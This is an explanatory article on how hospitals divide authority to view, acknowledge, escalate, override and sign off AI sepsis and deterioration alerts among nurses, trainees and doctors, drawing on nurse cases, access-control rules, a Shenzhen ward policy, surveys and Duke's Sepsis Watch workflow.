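# Who may finalise an AI-assisted clinical judgement: limits by role for nurses, prescribers and trainees

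## Who may see, act on, override and finalise an AI output

Hospitals use a growing range of software that reads patients' records and advises staff. One program scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Others suggest a diagnosis, draft a radiology report or prepare a drug order for somebody to sign. Each flag, score, suggestion or draft is an AI output. These programs are a type of clinical decision support system, as are older tools that apply fixed rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact.

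An AI output can help a patient only if somebody acts on it, and hospitals give staff different powers to act. A nurse may see a sepsis alert but have no authority to order the antibiotic. A trainee doctor may record a diagnosis that takes effect only when a senior colleague approves it with a countersignature. A person finalises a judgement by making it official, usually by signing it, and other staff then act on it. Professional regulators, hospital managers, software vendors and, recently, legislators all help decide who holds which power. They are trying to avoid two harms whose remedies conflict. A tired or inexperienced person may dismiss a correct alert, or a person who has judged the patient correctly at the bedside may lose an hour waiting for a signature from somebody who has not seen the patient.

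### From alert to signed order

In a hypothetical case, a patient had a bowel operation two days ago. At 2:10 a.m. her heart rate is up, her blood pressure is down, and her risk score crosses the hospital's threshold. The software alerts her nurse. Getting from that alert to a signed order for antibiotics requires five separate permissions.

To *view* an alert is to see it, perhaps with the readings behind it. Staff with view-only access can read the output but cannot record a decision on it. Choosing who can view alerts is a choice about authority, though hospitals do not always make it deliberately. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency-department system that paged the attending (the senior doctor who supervises) and the clinician responsible for placing orders, who was either a resident (a doctor in specialty training)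 or an advanced practitioner such as a nurse practitioner. The designers thought it would be valuable to reach the bedside nurses too, but could not because the nurses carried no pagers.

To *acknowledge* an output is to record that it was received. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, a vital sign outside its normal range for ten minutes triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and flashed on a display until somebody acknowledged it, at which point the system recorded the time. If nobody responded, the nurse got a reminder after 15 minutes, and at 30 minutes the alert went to the senior nurse in charge of the ward. From such a time stamp, the hospital can tell that a nurse had the message at 02:14, but not whether she thought the alert was right. To *adjudicate* the output is to record that judgement. If the software has one button for both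 acts, nobody can tell from the log which one the nurse meant.

To *escalate* is to pass the output, or a disagreement about it, to someone with more authority. In the wearable-sensor pilot, a timer did this automatically. In the invented case, the nurse decides to escalate when she finds her patient confused and clammy, and she rings the doctor on call.

To *override* an output is to decide against it. This usually means dismissing a flag, but a nurse who calls the doctor despite a low score is also overriding the output. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment, arrived after an evaluation for sepsis had begun, or interrupted urgent care. Some dismissed alerts because they were not on the patient's main team, which is hardly a clinical judgement. In *Hospital Digital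 Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of research on nurses' digital work, Xie, Liu and He (2026) warn against equating an override with fatigue or unsafe care. The message may have been a duplicate or a known exception, or the clinician may have been right.

In this case, to *finalise* means to sign the order. The doctor examines the patient, agrees that sepsis is likely, and signs the order for blood cultures and antibiotics. The nurse may have entered that order herself. In athenahealth's guide to its hospital record system, *User Roles and Permissions for Hospitals*, the nursing role can enter orders but lacks the "Orders Sign-off" permission, which the physician roles have.

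### A sample division by role

The table shows one way to share these permissions for a deterioration alert. It is an illustration and describes no particular hospital.

| Role | View | Acknowledge | Escalate | Override a flag | Finalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Own patients | Yes | To charge nurse or doctor | Proposes dismissal; a doctor countersigns | No; may type an order for a prescriber to sign |
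| Charge nurse (runs the shift) | Whole ward | Yes, if the bedside nurse has not | To doctor on call | Alone for duplicates and sensor faults; otherwise as bedside nurse | No |
| Trainee doctor | Own team's patients | Yes | To senior doctor | Yes, with a written reason; senior doctor countersigns if the score is very high | Routine orders; a diagnosis stays provisional until the senior doctor signs |
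| Prescriber (doctor or nurse practitioner) | Own team's patients | Yes | To senior doctor | Yes, with a written reason | Yes, within the licence |
| Senior doctor | Whole service | Yes | To another specialty | Yes, including reversal of a colleague's dismissal | Yes; also countersigns |

Everyone listed in the table may escalate by calling for help, whether or not the software has flagged the patient. Hospitals have much more room to disagree about the override column, especially the bedside nurse's cell.

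Real systems can divide permissions more finely than this. athenahealth makes co-signing another clinician's note a separate permission. Its role for physician extenders, who do part of a doctor's work with or without supervision, lets them sign orders, prescriptions and notes but not co-sign. A hospital can also grant some permissions individually, such as permission to sign admission orders.

### Licence, hospital policy and software settings

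A professional licence defines its holder's scope of practice, which is the set of acts they may legally perform. In the United States this scope varies by state, so a nurse practitioner may be free to prescribe alone in one state but need a doctor's agreement in another. Hospital policy can narrow this scope but not widen it. For instance, a hospital may require a trainee with full legal power to prescribe to get a countersignature before cancelling treatment for sepsis. Software settings then apply the policy by enabling buttons only for permitted users.

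The usual mechanism is role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "nurse" and assigns people to it, instead of listing what each employee may do. *Role Based Access Control*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, traces the formal model to David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn in 1992; it became an American national standard in 2004. A person may perform an action only if at least one of their roles contains the permission for it. When a bedside nurse becomes a charge nurse, the administrator changes her role and does not edit the permissions. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn write that users have no discretionary access. Administrators assign roles according to users' responsibilities and qualifications, so a nurse cannot grant herself the power to sign.

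This logic does not check licences. In athenahealth, whoever grants permission to sign prescriptions must verify that the user may prescribe in that state. The guide also describes an optional feature, "Allow mid-levels to be assigned as Admitting/Attending", which gives nurse practitioners, physician assistants and nurse anaesthetists the same capabilities as attending doctors and lets them sign admission, transfer and discharge orders. Enabling it is a decision about professional authority, which ideally involves people outside the IT department.

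Strict roles would be dangerous if the only person who could open a chart were busy in an operating theatre. In the US federal regulations on health data, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (eCFR) requires hospitals to give every user a unique identity, have a procedure for obtaining necessary patient information in an emergency, and record and examine activity in their systems. Staff often call using the emergency procedure "breaking the glass". If a nurse uses it to open a record outside her role, the audit log (the stored record of who saw an output, what they decided and when) shows that she did. The procedure gives staff access to information, but does not entitle them to sign an order their licence does not allow.

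For most of 2026 it was uncertain whether US record software would still need access and audit controls to win federal certification. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites a survey in which 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024, so the certification criteria affect nearly all hospitals. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the criteria, had proposed removing 34 of the 60. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists access control, auditable events and audit reports among the removals. The final rule of 28 October 2026 kept all the privacy and security criteria but trimmed the one for decision support. From 28 December 2026 developers no longer have to supply "source attributes", the background facts about a tool, or meet risk-management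 requirements for predictive tools.

A log helps settle who answers for an override only if it records the right details. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum that certified software has had to let users record: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. A limited set of users can export these data, and ONC's *Decision support* explains that the organisation identifies who has such privileges. The minimum applies to what ONC calls evidence-based interventions, not to predictive ones, so a hospital that buys an AI risk score may need to require the same record in its contract.

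### What a permission cannot supply

Access control can stop a nurse from dismissing a sepsis alert, but it doesn't make the doctor who may dismiss it any better at telling sepsis from an ordinary fast heartbeat after surgery. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what people need to intervene usefully in an AI system's work. They need authority, which the paper defines as having access or permissions, as well as skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination. Assigning someone a role in a database gives them only the authority, and the other requirements depend on training, staffing and temperament.

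They also warn about oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A bedside nurse who must acknowledge every alert, may dismiss none and cannot order treatment is close to that position, especially if the doctor does not ring back. Adding a second person can create a different problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. On a ward, a nurse could similarly dismiss alerts more freely because a doctor will check, while the doctor countersigns because the nurse has been at the bedside.

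Badly designed software can waste staff's competence. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined the children's intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital, where an automatic alert led to a second screening form for the nurse. Alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable, often after the bedside team had already recognised severe sepsis, and routine respiratory treatments prompted about 15% of them. If a nurse did not complete the form as the interface required, the original alert was not silenced and further alerts followed. The nurses had all the permissions they needed, but the investigators worried that tired nurses might start to close or skip alerts inappropriately.

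### How widely to share the power to override

The plainest reason to restrict overrides is that once someone dismisses a correct flag, it may disappear from everyone else's screen while the patient gets worse. Differences in training make this more worrying, and there is some evidence that override rates vary by career stage. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 medication alerts from an older kind of tool in an academic emergency department. Physicians overrode 64% of them. Residents overrode 64.2%, fellows (doctors in advanced training) 61.1% and faculty 55.9%, and the odds of an override were still about a quarter lower for faculty than for residents after adjustment for other factors. I would not build a policy on that gap, because residents received nine in ten of the alerts and an override rate cannot show which overrides were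 mistakes.

Limiting who may dismiss an alert also helps ensure that someone is clearly responsible for it. If five people can dismiss an alert, each may assume that another has looked at the patient. Xie and colleagues observe that a monitoring system that detects a change but does not route it to an accountable clinician can shift the burden without improving the response. Laws that require human oversight make it riskier for a hospital not to name the person responsible. However, limiting who may dismiss alerts does not address automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

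One argument for letting more people override an AI output is that bedside staff may have information the software lacks. For example, a nurse may know that a patient's heart rate jumped because the patient had just walked to the bathroom, while the software has only the heart rate. Health professionals in the studies behind *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* said their advantages over alert systems were expertise, intuition and the visible cues they get from direct contact with patients. They placed final responsibility for decisions with the clinician. Staff beliefs about their own skill are weaker evidence than measurements of it, but another study supports these health professionals' complaints about false alarms. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate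 or informative.

If most alerts are false alarms, a rule that sends every alert to a doctor takes up scarce time with false alarms. At night, one senior doctor may cover several wards. If a nurse's dismissal needs that doctor's countersignature, the alert stays open and keeps interrupting the nurse until the doctor is free. How much this matters depends on how many true alarms nurses would dismiss and how a long queue affects a doctor's attention.

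### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The AI flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 patients who do not have sepsis, so about 30% of its 135 alerts are correct. If every alert goes to a doctor, doctors carry out 135 reviews.

Now suppose that nurses can dismiss alerts on their own authority and are fairly good at it. They dismiss 60% of the false alerts, which is 57, and 10% of the true ones, which is 4. Doctors receive the remaining 74 alerts, of which 38 are false and 36 are true. Their workload has fallen by 45%, and nearly half of the alerts they see are now true. But they no longer see the alerts for four septic patients whom the software had correctly flagged.

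The hospital could require a doctor to countersign each dismissal. Doctors would then review the nurses' 61 dismissals as well as the 74 alerts the nurses passed on, bringing the total back to 135 reviews. A nurse's note may make some of those reviews quicker. Apart from that, the hospital would lose all the time it had saved, and it would recover four patients only if the doctors noticed them.

Letting nurses dismiss alerts independently can find more septic patients if a longer queue makes doctors miss more cases. If doctors with 74 alerts recognise all 36 septic patients among them, doctors with 135 alerts must recognise at least 90% of their 40 to do as well. If the 61 extra alerts, nearly all of them false, tire or hurry the doctors into missing five patients, they find 35, one fewer than if nurses had dismissed those alerts. In general, if doctors catch a share *c* of the true cases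 in the short queue and a share *d* in the long one, independent dismissal by nurses finds more patients when 36*c* is greater than 40*d*, or *d* is below 0.9*c*. A hospital would have to measure both shares to know which policy finds more patients.

Two other forms of checking would take less of doctors' time. A doctor who reviewed a random fifth of the dismissals would add about 12 reviews and find, on average, slightly fewer than one of the four patients. This would help the hospital learn how well nurses judge alerts, but it would usually miss most of the four. A charge nurse could countersign instead, which would spare the doctors but add 61 reviews to the work of running the ward. Xie and colleagues caution that checking AI outputs becomes invisible work for bedside nurses unless the hospital settles who checks, how thoroughly, how staff record corrections and escalations, and how it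 monitors performance across patient groups and shifts.

None of these rules helps the ten septic patients whom the AI never flagged, because there is no alert to dismiss or countersign. These patients depend on a nurse or doctor who doubts the low score and has the authority to call for help anyway.

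## When a nurse disagrees with the alert: two American hospitals and a written rule in Shenzhen

### A blood test in Sacramento

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the software had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, a nurse had to follow the sepsis protocol once the software flagged a patient, and needed a doctor's approval to override the flag. She said she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. The Wall Street Journal reported her account in June 2023, and *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises it.

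UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that the steps after a sepsis alert, such as taking blood, are recommended and not required. The hospital said that a nurse who feels strongly that the steps make no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

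Beebe is the only source for her reading of the patient, her belief that she needed approval and her fear of discipline, and the hospital disputes the last two. Becker's quotes no written protocol that would settle what the rule was, and both sides may have been describing it honestly. A policy can call a step "recommended" while the people running a shift treat it as compulsory. A nurse told to use her judgement and contact the doctor may take that as an instruction to get permission. The exception for blatant breaches also leaves her uncertain, because ignoring a sepsis flag may look blatant only after the patient gets worse.

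The negative result supports Beebe's view of the patient, but it doesn't mean she should have skipped the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a case of sepsis is 99 times as harmful as drawing blood unnecessarily, and that the test always catches sepsis. If the chance of sepsis is *p*, skipping the test has an expected harm of 99*p*, and drawing the blood has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Skipping is better only when *p* is below 1%, so a nurse who is 95% sure that the alert is wrong should still draw the blood.

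Now suppose the nurse also expects to be disciplined if she overrides the alert and the patient has sepsis, and she gives that penalty a weight of 100 on the same scale. She will skip the test only when 199*p* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below 0.5%. If the chance of sepsis is between 0.5% and 1%, the threat of discipline leads her to do a test that the patient would be better off without.

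Leukaemia makes the case harder to judge. It can distort the blood counts that sepsis tools often use, which favours Beebe's reading, but it also weakens a patient's defences against infection, so missing sepsis is more dangerous.

Beebe has a declared position in this dispute, as she represents the California Nurses Association, a union, at UC Davis. In *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), a union magazine article, she complained of false alarms and missed cases, saying she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis alert ever going off. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story in IBJ, quotes her as saying that false alarms were so common that it was hard to tell which alerts were accurate.

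The hospital ended up closer to Beebe's view on a different device. In 2023 UC Davis began a pilot of the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe found its alerts vague and objected that these readings change late in a stroke, one of the conditions the hospital hoped to catch early. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. That lends some weight to her judgement of monitoring tools, though it is not evidence about the patient with leukaemia.

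### Fluids for a dialysis patient in Henderson

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to follow the protocol for a patient whom the hospital's software had flagged for sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) gives the fullest account. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. After the software flagged her, the charge nurse told him to follow the protocol by putting her in a room at once, taking her vital signs and starting intravenous fluids.

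Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that her body might not be able to clear the usual large volume of fluid, which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted on the fluid because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

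A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case, and that it sees AI as one of many tools that support but do not supersede the care team's judgement. So the hospital has neither confirmed nor denied the story, which rests almost entirely on Hart's account.

The published versions also differ. In the Associated Press account that Euronews ran, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), Hart raised his concern with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. After the doctor intervened, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. This version does not mention a refusal or dopamine. Neither outlet quotes the doctor or the supervising nurse. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, bases its entry only on the Scientific American article and qualifies the title with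 "purportedly" and "reportedly". Whether the tool was AI is also uncertain, since the Associated Press calls it only the hospital's computer system.

All the versions agree on the main sequence of events: software flagged the patient, a senior nurse insisted on the protocol, the bedside nurse objected because of the patient's kidneys, and a doctor changed the treatment. If this is accurate, no doctor had decided that this particular woman should have a large dose of fluid before the nurses disagreed. A protocol of this kind works like an order written in advance for a typical patient, and here the alert triggered it.

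Hart's objection also differed from Beebe's. Beebe thought her patient did not have sepsis, whereas Hart objected to the treatment. His reason would hold even if the alert was correct, because a septic patient on dialysis still cannot clear the fluid. A hospital that gives staff one button for "disagree with alert" would lose this distinction. Hart might have accepted the flag but rejected the fluids, and a record that he had "overridden a sepsis alert" would misdescribe what he did.

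### The written rule in Shenzhen

The Guangming branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital, in southern China, has put its division of authority in writing. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot there on a 26-bed ward for soft-tissue injuries. "Caregiver-free" means that trained assistants do the bedside care that relatives often provide in Chinese hospitals. The ward's software monitors vital signs, detects falls and reminds nurses of tasks. It also uses DeepSeek, a language model developed in China, to suggest traditional Chinese medicine diagnoses.

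Licensed doctors may override any AI recommendation, including alerts meant for nurses. On their own authority, nurses may reject suggested tasks such as measuring vital signs or changing a patient's position. They must consult a doctor before overriding a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override for audit.

A stricter procedure covers the traditional diagnoses. The software first compares the language model's output with structured data such as symptoms and laboratory tests, and raises a high-risk alert if the two conflict. A licensed doctor of traditional medicine with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reviews the output beside the original clinical data. The doctor may accept it, modify it with a recorded reason, or reject it and make the diagnosis unaided. Only the version this doctor approves becomes the official diagnosis in the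 patient's record. Peng and colleagues do not extend the three-year minimum to the doctor whom a nurse consults about an alert.

The policy also assigns liability for harm. The developers (the hospital's own AI centre and a contracted company) are liable for harm caused directly by a proven design flaw, inadequate training data or an uncorrected known error. The hospital is responsible for deploying the system properly, training staff, maintaining the audit logs and keeping to the approved clinical uses. Treating clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision, and a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong by the prevailing standard of care, hospital administrators, the developer and independent experts review the case together and divide the liability.

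This arrangement gives a doubtful doctor a reason to accept the AI's advice. She is liable if she overrides advice that was right, but may share the liability with the developer and the hospital if she follows advice that was wrong. The published summary contains no exception for an override that was reasonable on the evidence at the time but later proved mistaken. It also leaves the nurse's position unclear. Peng and colleagues define the clinicians who may override the AI as licensed physicians, and they do not say what happens to a nurse who consults a doctor, gets the doctor's agreement and turns out to be wrong.

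### What the Shenzhen ward measured

Peng and colleagues compared 108 patients from January to March 2025 with 108 from April to June, after the whole system went live. The median time to respond to an alert fell from 8.4 minutes to 2.1. Nurses' documentation time fell from 47.3 minutes per patient per day to 18.6, and the distance they walked fell from 8.4 km a shift to 3.2. The interruptions patients reported fell from 3.2 a night to 1.2.

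None of this tests the override rule, because Peng and colleagues do not report how many overrides occurred, how often nurses consulted doctors, or how often either was right. A faster response to an alert is good only if it suits the patient, and the response of Hart's charge nurse was fast but unsuitable. The study's planned primary outcomes included medication errors, pressure injuries and early detection of deterioration such as sepsis, but the published results contain no figures for any of them.

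The comparison is weak even for the outcomes it does cover. The study had no second ward without the system, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from everything else that changed on the ward that spring. The hospital installed sensors in February and added the AI in March, so part of the "before" period came after the change had begun. The trend analysis used three monthly data points before and three after. Peng and colleagues were also evaluating a system that their own hospital had built and was promoting as a model for others.

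### The Shenzhen rule in Sacramento and Henderson

Under the Shenzhen rule, Beebe would probably still have had to call a doctor. A sepsis alert is close to a diagnostic recommendation, and a nurse there must consult before overriding one. Nurses can refuse tasks on their own, but the policy's examples of tasks are routine reminders and turning patients, whereas a blood test for suspected sepsis is part of making a diagnosis.

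This is very close to what UC Davis said its rule already was, that a nurse who disagrees should use her judgement and contact the doctor. The main benefit of a written policy for Beebe would have been knowing for certain that the software could not oblige her to draw the blood if a doctor agreed with her. She would still not have known whether "consult" meant that the doctor had to agree or only that they had to talk, in which case she could have declined even if the doctor disagreed. The policy's wording allows either reading, so a hospital that copied it would need to choose one.

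Beebe thought the test was unnecessary, but she did what the alert prompted. Because there was no override to store, the log would not have recorded her disagreement. A hospital that audited only overrides would count her as a nurse who agreed with the software. To find cases like hers, it would have to let staff record disagreement even when they comply.

The rule would have changed more for Hart, but it would not have applied to him, because Peng and colleagues say the hospital does not yet use the system for emergency or intensive care patients. If a hospital extended the rule to its emergency department, a nurse in Hart's position would have to consult a doctor before refusing to give fluids, because giving fluids is treatment. Nothing in the rule would let the charge nurse settle the disagreement, since she is a nurse too. In Hart's case a doctor happened to overhear them, and requiring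 him to call one would have been a real improvement on relying on that chance.

But the rule does not specify what the nurse should do for the patient while waiting for the doctor. "Consult before overriding" could mean that Hart must start the fluids and call the doctor, or that he may hold them until the doctor answers. For a woman with very low blood pressure and failing kidneys, both are dangerous. The rule could let a nurse hold a treatment that she believes could cause serious harm, carry on with low-risk tests, and call a second named doctor if the first does not answer within a few minutes. Then Beebe would draw the blood while she waited, and Hart would not start the fluids.

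The Shenzhen rule would also be hard to apply in Henderson because it covers AI recommendations, and Hart was arguing with a person who was enforcing a hospital protocol. The charge nurse could have replied that the AI had only raised a flag and that the fluids were the hospital's own standard treatment. To cover Hart's case, the rule would have to include any treatment that an AI output triggers, whoever gives the instruction.

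Consulting a doctor about every disputed alert also takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate each one. He told Hwang that following up false alerts could take him close to an hour, because he had to call the attending physician and they both had to write a report. Kaiser told Scientific American that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its AI tools and leaves decisions with the care team. The Shenzhen ward avoids some of this work by letting nurses dismiss task reminders on their own. This is probably the most useful part of its rule during a busy shift.

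### How many nurses report pressure to follow alerts

Beebe and Hart are only two nurses, and most of the evidence on how common their experience is comes from one union, National Nurses United. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, though it does not rule out that AI could help them. The union has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

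Becker's Hospital Review reported the Beebe case together with the union's survey of 1,042 registered nurses. About 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So roughly one in six of all the nurses surveyed had been prompted to make such a choice and could not override the algorithm on their own authority. The question covered staffing as well as patient care, so some of these nurses may have been referring to staffing decisions.

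In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members, 29% said they could not override the software when they disagreed with its determinations. Advisory Board (2024), apparently describing the same survey, reports that 40% of nurses whose hospitals automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Being unable to edit a score is a milder restriction than being unable to refuse a treatment, but it still matters if the score decides how many nurses work the next shift. At Keck Medicine of USC, in Los Angeles, nurses who objected to such a system won a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of nursing care needed.

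Wells and Park (2026) add more detailed testimony in *AI Comes for Nursing*, written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre that is openly critical of AI companies. They call "AI" a marketing term. They open with Susan, a composite character based on real nurses' experiences. Susan cannot find anyone on staff with the power to override the scheduling software. She also checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

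According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 more. All of them belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge they cannot tell how common these experiences are, or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. HCA Healthcare, whose scheduling software the nurses criticised, objected that comments from 16 union members were not a reasonable measure of the software's effects. This is a fair objection to any estimate of frequency, but a weaker answer to the nurses' descriptions of what happened to them, which a hospital could check against its own schedules and logs.

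The sources also overlap. Wells and Park cite the union's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article about Hart and Beebe to support their statement that nurses lack guidance about responsibility. The survey, the article and the AI Now report are therefore not fully independent evidence for that claim.

Black Book Research, a market research firm outside the union, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI. About 71% said a system could trace activities to a particular nurse, and 51% said managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. A third were less willing to report a near miss. These answers suggest a drawback to logging every override, as Shenzhen does. If managers use the log to appraise nurses, a nurse's safest course is to follow the alert,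 and the hospital loses the disagreements the log is meant to record.

Nurses can be wrong about alerts. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that developers build tools without nurses, but he is hopeful about sepsis warnings. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he gives the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. Software can connect that trend with a borderline fever, one episode of vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. A nurse who has just met the patient may find each of these unremarkable, and that possibility is the best argument for making her talk to somebody before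 she dismisses the alert.

### Who intends to override: a survey in Timișoara

A rule that lets nurses disagree is of little use if they are too tired to read the alert or too worried to question it. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 registered nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was introducing three kinds of AI. One gave patients colour-coded risk scores and prompted nurses to escalate, another reordered nurses' task lists, and a third suggested text for nursing notes.

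The nurses rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's advice in eight written scenarios. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse can dismiss the alert and proceed with her plan. The average total score was 14.3 on a scale from 8 to 40, so most nurses were not eager to override. The survey also measured alert fatigue, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience, psychological safety (how free staff feel to voice concerns and admit mistakes on their unit) and moral distress (the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it). Beebe used the term "moral distress" about her blood test.

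Clej and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the nurses into three groups by their answers on workload and wellbeing. They named the groups afterwards, based on how each had answered the questions about AI, calling 64 nurses (26.8%) over-trusting, 98 (41.0%) balanced and 77 (32.2%) resistant. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least tired and distressed, and they had the lowest intention to override. The researchers did not measure how accurate the alerts were, so the study cannot show that these nurses trusted the AI too much or that the balanced group trusted it the right amount.

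Alert fatigue was most strongly associated with the intention to override. The average override score was 9.4 in the third of nurses with the least fatigue and 18.9 in the third with the most. After adjustment for other factors, nurses who scored five points higher on the fatigue scale scored 1.6 points higher on the override scale, on average. Moral distress, a heavier mental workload and work in critical care were also associated with a stronger intention to override. Nurses on night or rotating shifts scored higher than day staff, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Together, the measured factors explained about a third of the variation in override scores between nurses.

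Part of the link with fatigue may come from the questionnaire itself. One item on the fatigue scale covers dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them. Nurses who agree that they do this will probably also say they would dismiss an alert in a scenario, so the two scales partly measure the same habit.

Nurses who felt safer speaking up had a lower intention to override, even though overriding an alert takes some confidence. Clej and colleagues suggest that overriding may become reflexive or covert where staff feel unsafe, while a safer climate may allow more deliberate decisions. If they are right, a nurse who can tell a colleague "I think this alert is wrong" has less need to dismiss it quietly. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the association between fatigue and override intention, and this indirect link was weaker where psychological safety was higher.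 But the nurses answered every question in a single session, so the survey cannot show which came first. Distress may make nurses resist the AI, or nurses who already distrust it may find working with it more distressing.

Only 47 of the 239 respondents had received formal training on any of the tools, and some answers may reflect opinions about AI in general more than experience with these alerts. Clej and colleagues had no system logs to match with the questionnaires, so they could not check whether a nurse who said she would dismiss an alert ever did so, or what then happened to the patient.

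## Who answers a sepsis alert: Duke, Johns Hopkins and UC San Diego

Before an alert like the ones Melissa Beebe and Adam Hart argued about can go out, a hospital has to decide who should receive it. Three American university health systems used AI to score each patient's risk of sepsis but chose different people to receive the alerts. Duke sent them to a nurse elsewhere in the hospital, who rang the emergency doctor. Johns Hopkins showed them to the whole care team but asked the people who can write orders to rule on them. UC San Diego sent them to the emergency nurse looking after the patient, who decided whether the doctor needed to know at once.

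TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, went into use in a community hospital's emergency department in November 2017. Duke launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018, and UC San Diego started using COMPOSER in December 2022. All three calculate the risk of sepsis from the patient's record, and staff make the diagnosis.

### Duke: one nurse for the whole emergency department

Duke had already tried sending frontline staff computer alerts about deteriorating patients, but the staff grew tired of them and outcomes did not improve. For Sepsis Watch it chose the rapid response nurses instead, who have critical care experience and help with patients throughout the hospital. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how, on each 12-hour shift, one of these nurses carried a tablet showing every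 adult in the emergency department as a coloured card. Black meant the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and red meant a high risk of meeting them soon. On an average day there were about 14 black cards and 7 red ones.

For each black or red card, the nurse read the patient's chart and rang the attending, the senior doctor. The attending could agree to treat for sepsis, ask the nurse to keep watching, or rule sepsis out. No patient went on the treatment list until the attending had reviewed the case independently and confirmed it. Emergency staff ordered and carried out all the tests and treatment. The rapid response nurse tracked the "bundle", a set of steps such as blood cultures and antibiotics that a septic patient should receive within a few hours, and rang the bedside nurse if an ordered step was still outstanding.

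At first, the nurse could not set aside a red or black card on her own. She gained a little discretion after Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven attendings for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Duke stopped requiring a call when the emergency doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment. This spared doctors some redundant calls, but they still decided unresolved cases.

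The nurses also had some control over when they rang, although the workflow did not give them this. Some were uneasy about ringing with so little information and waited for more to appear in the patient's record. Sandhu points out that the model was already good at predicting sepsis within an hour of the patient's arrival, so these waits used up some of the early warning.

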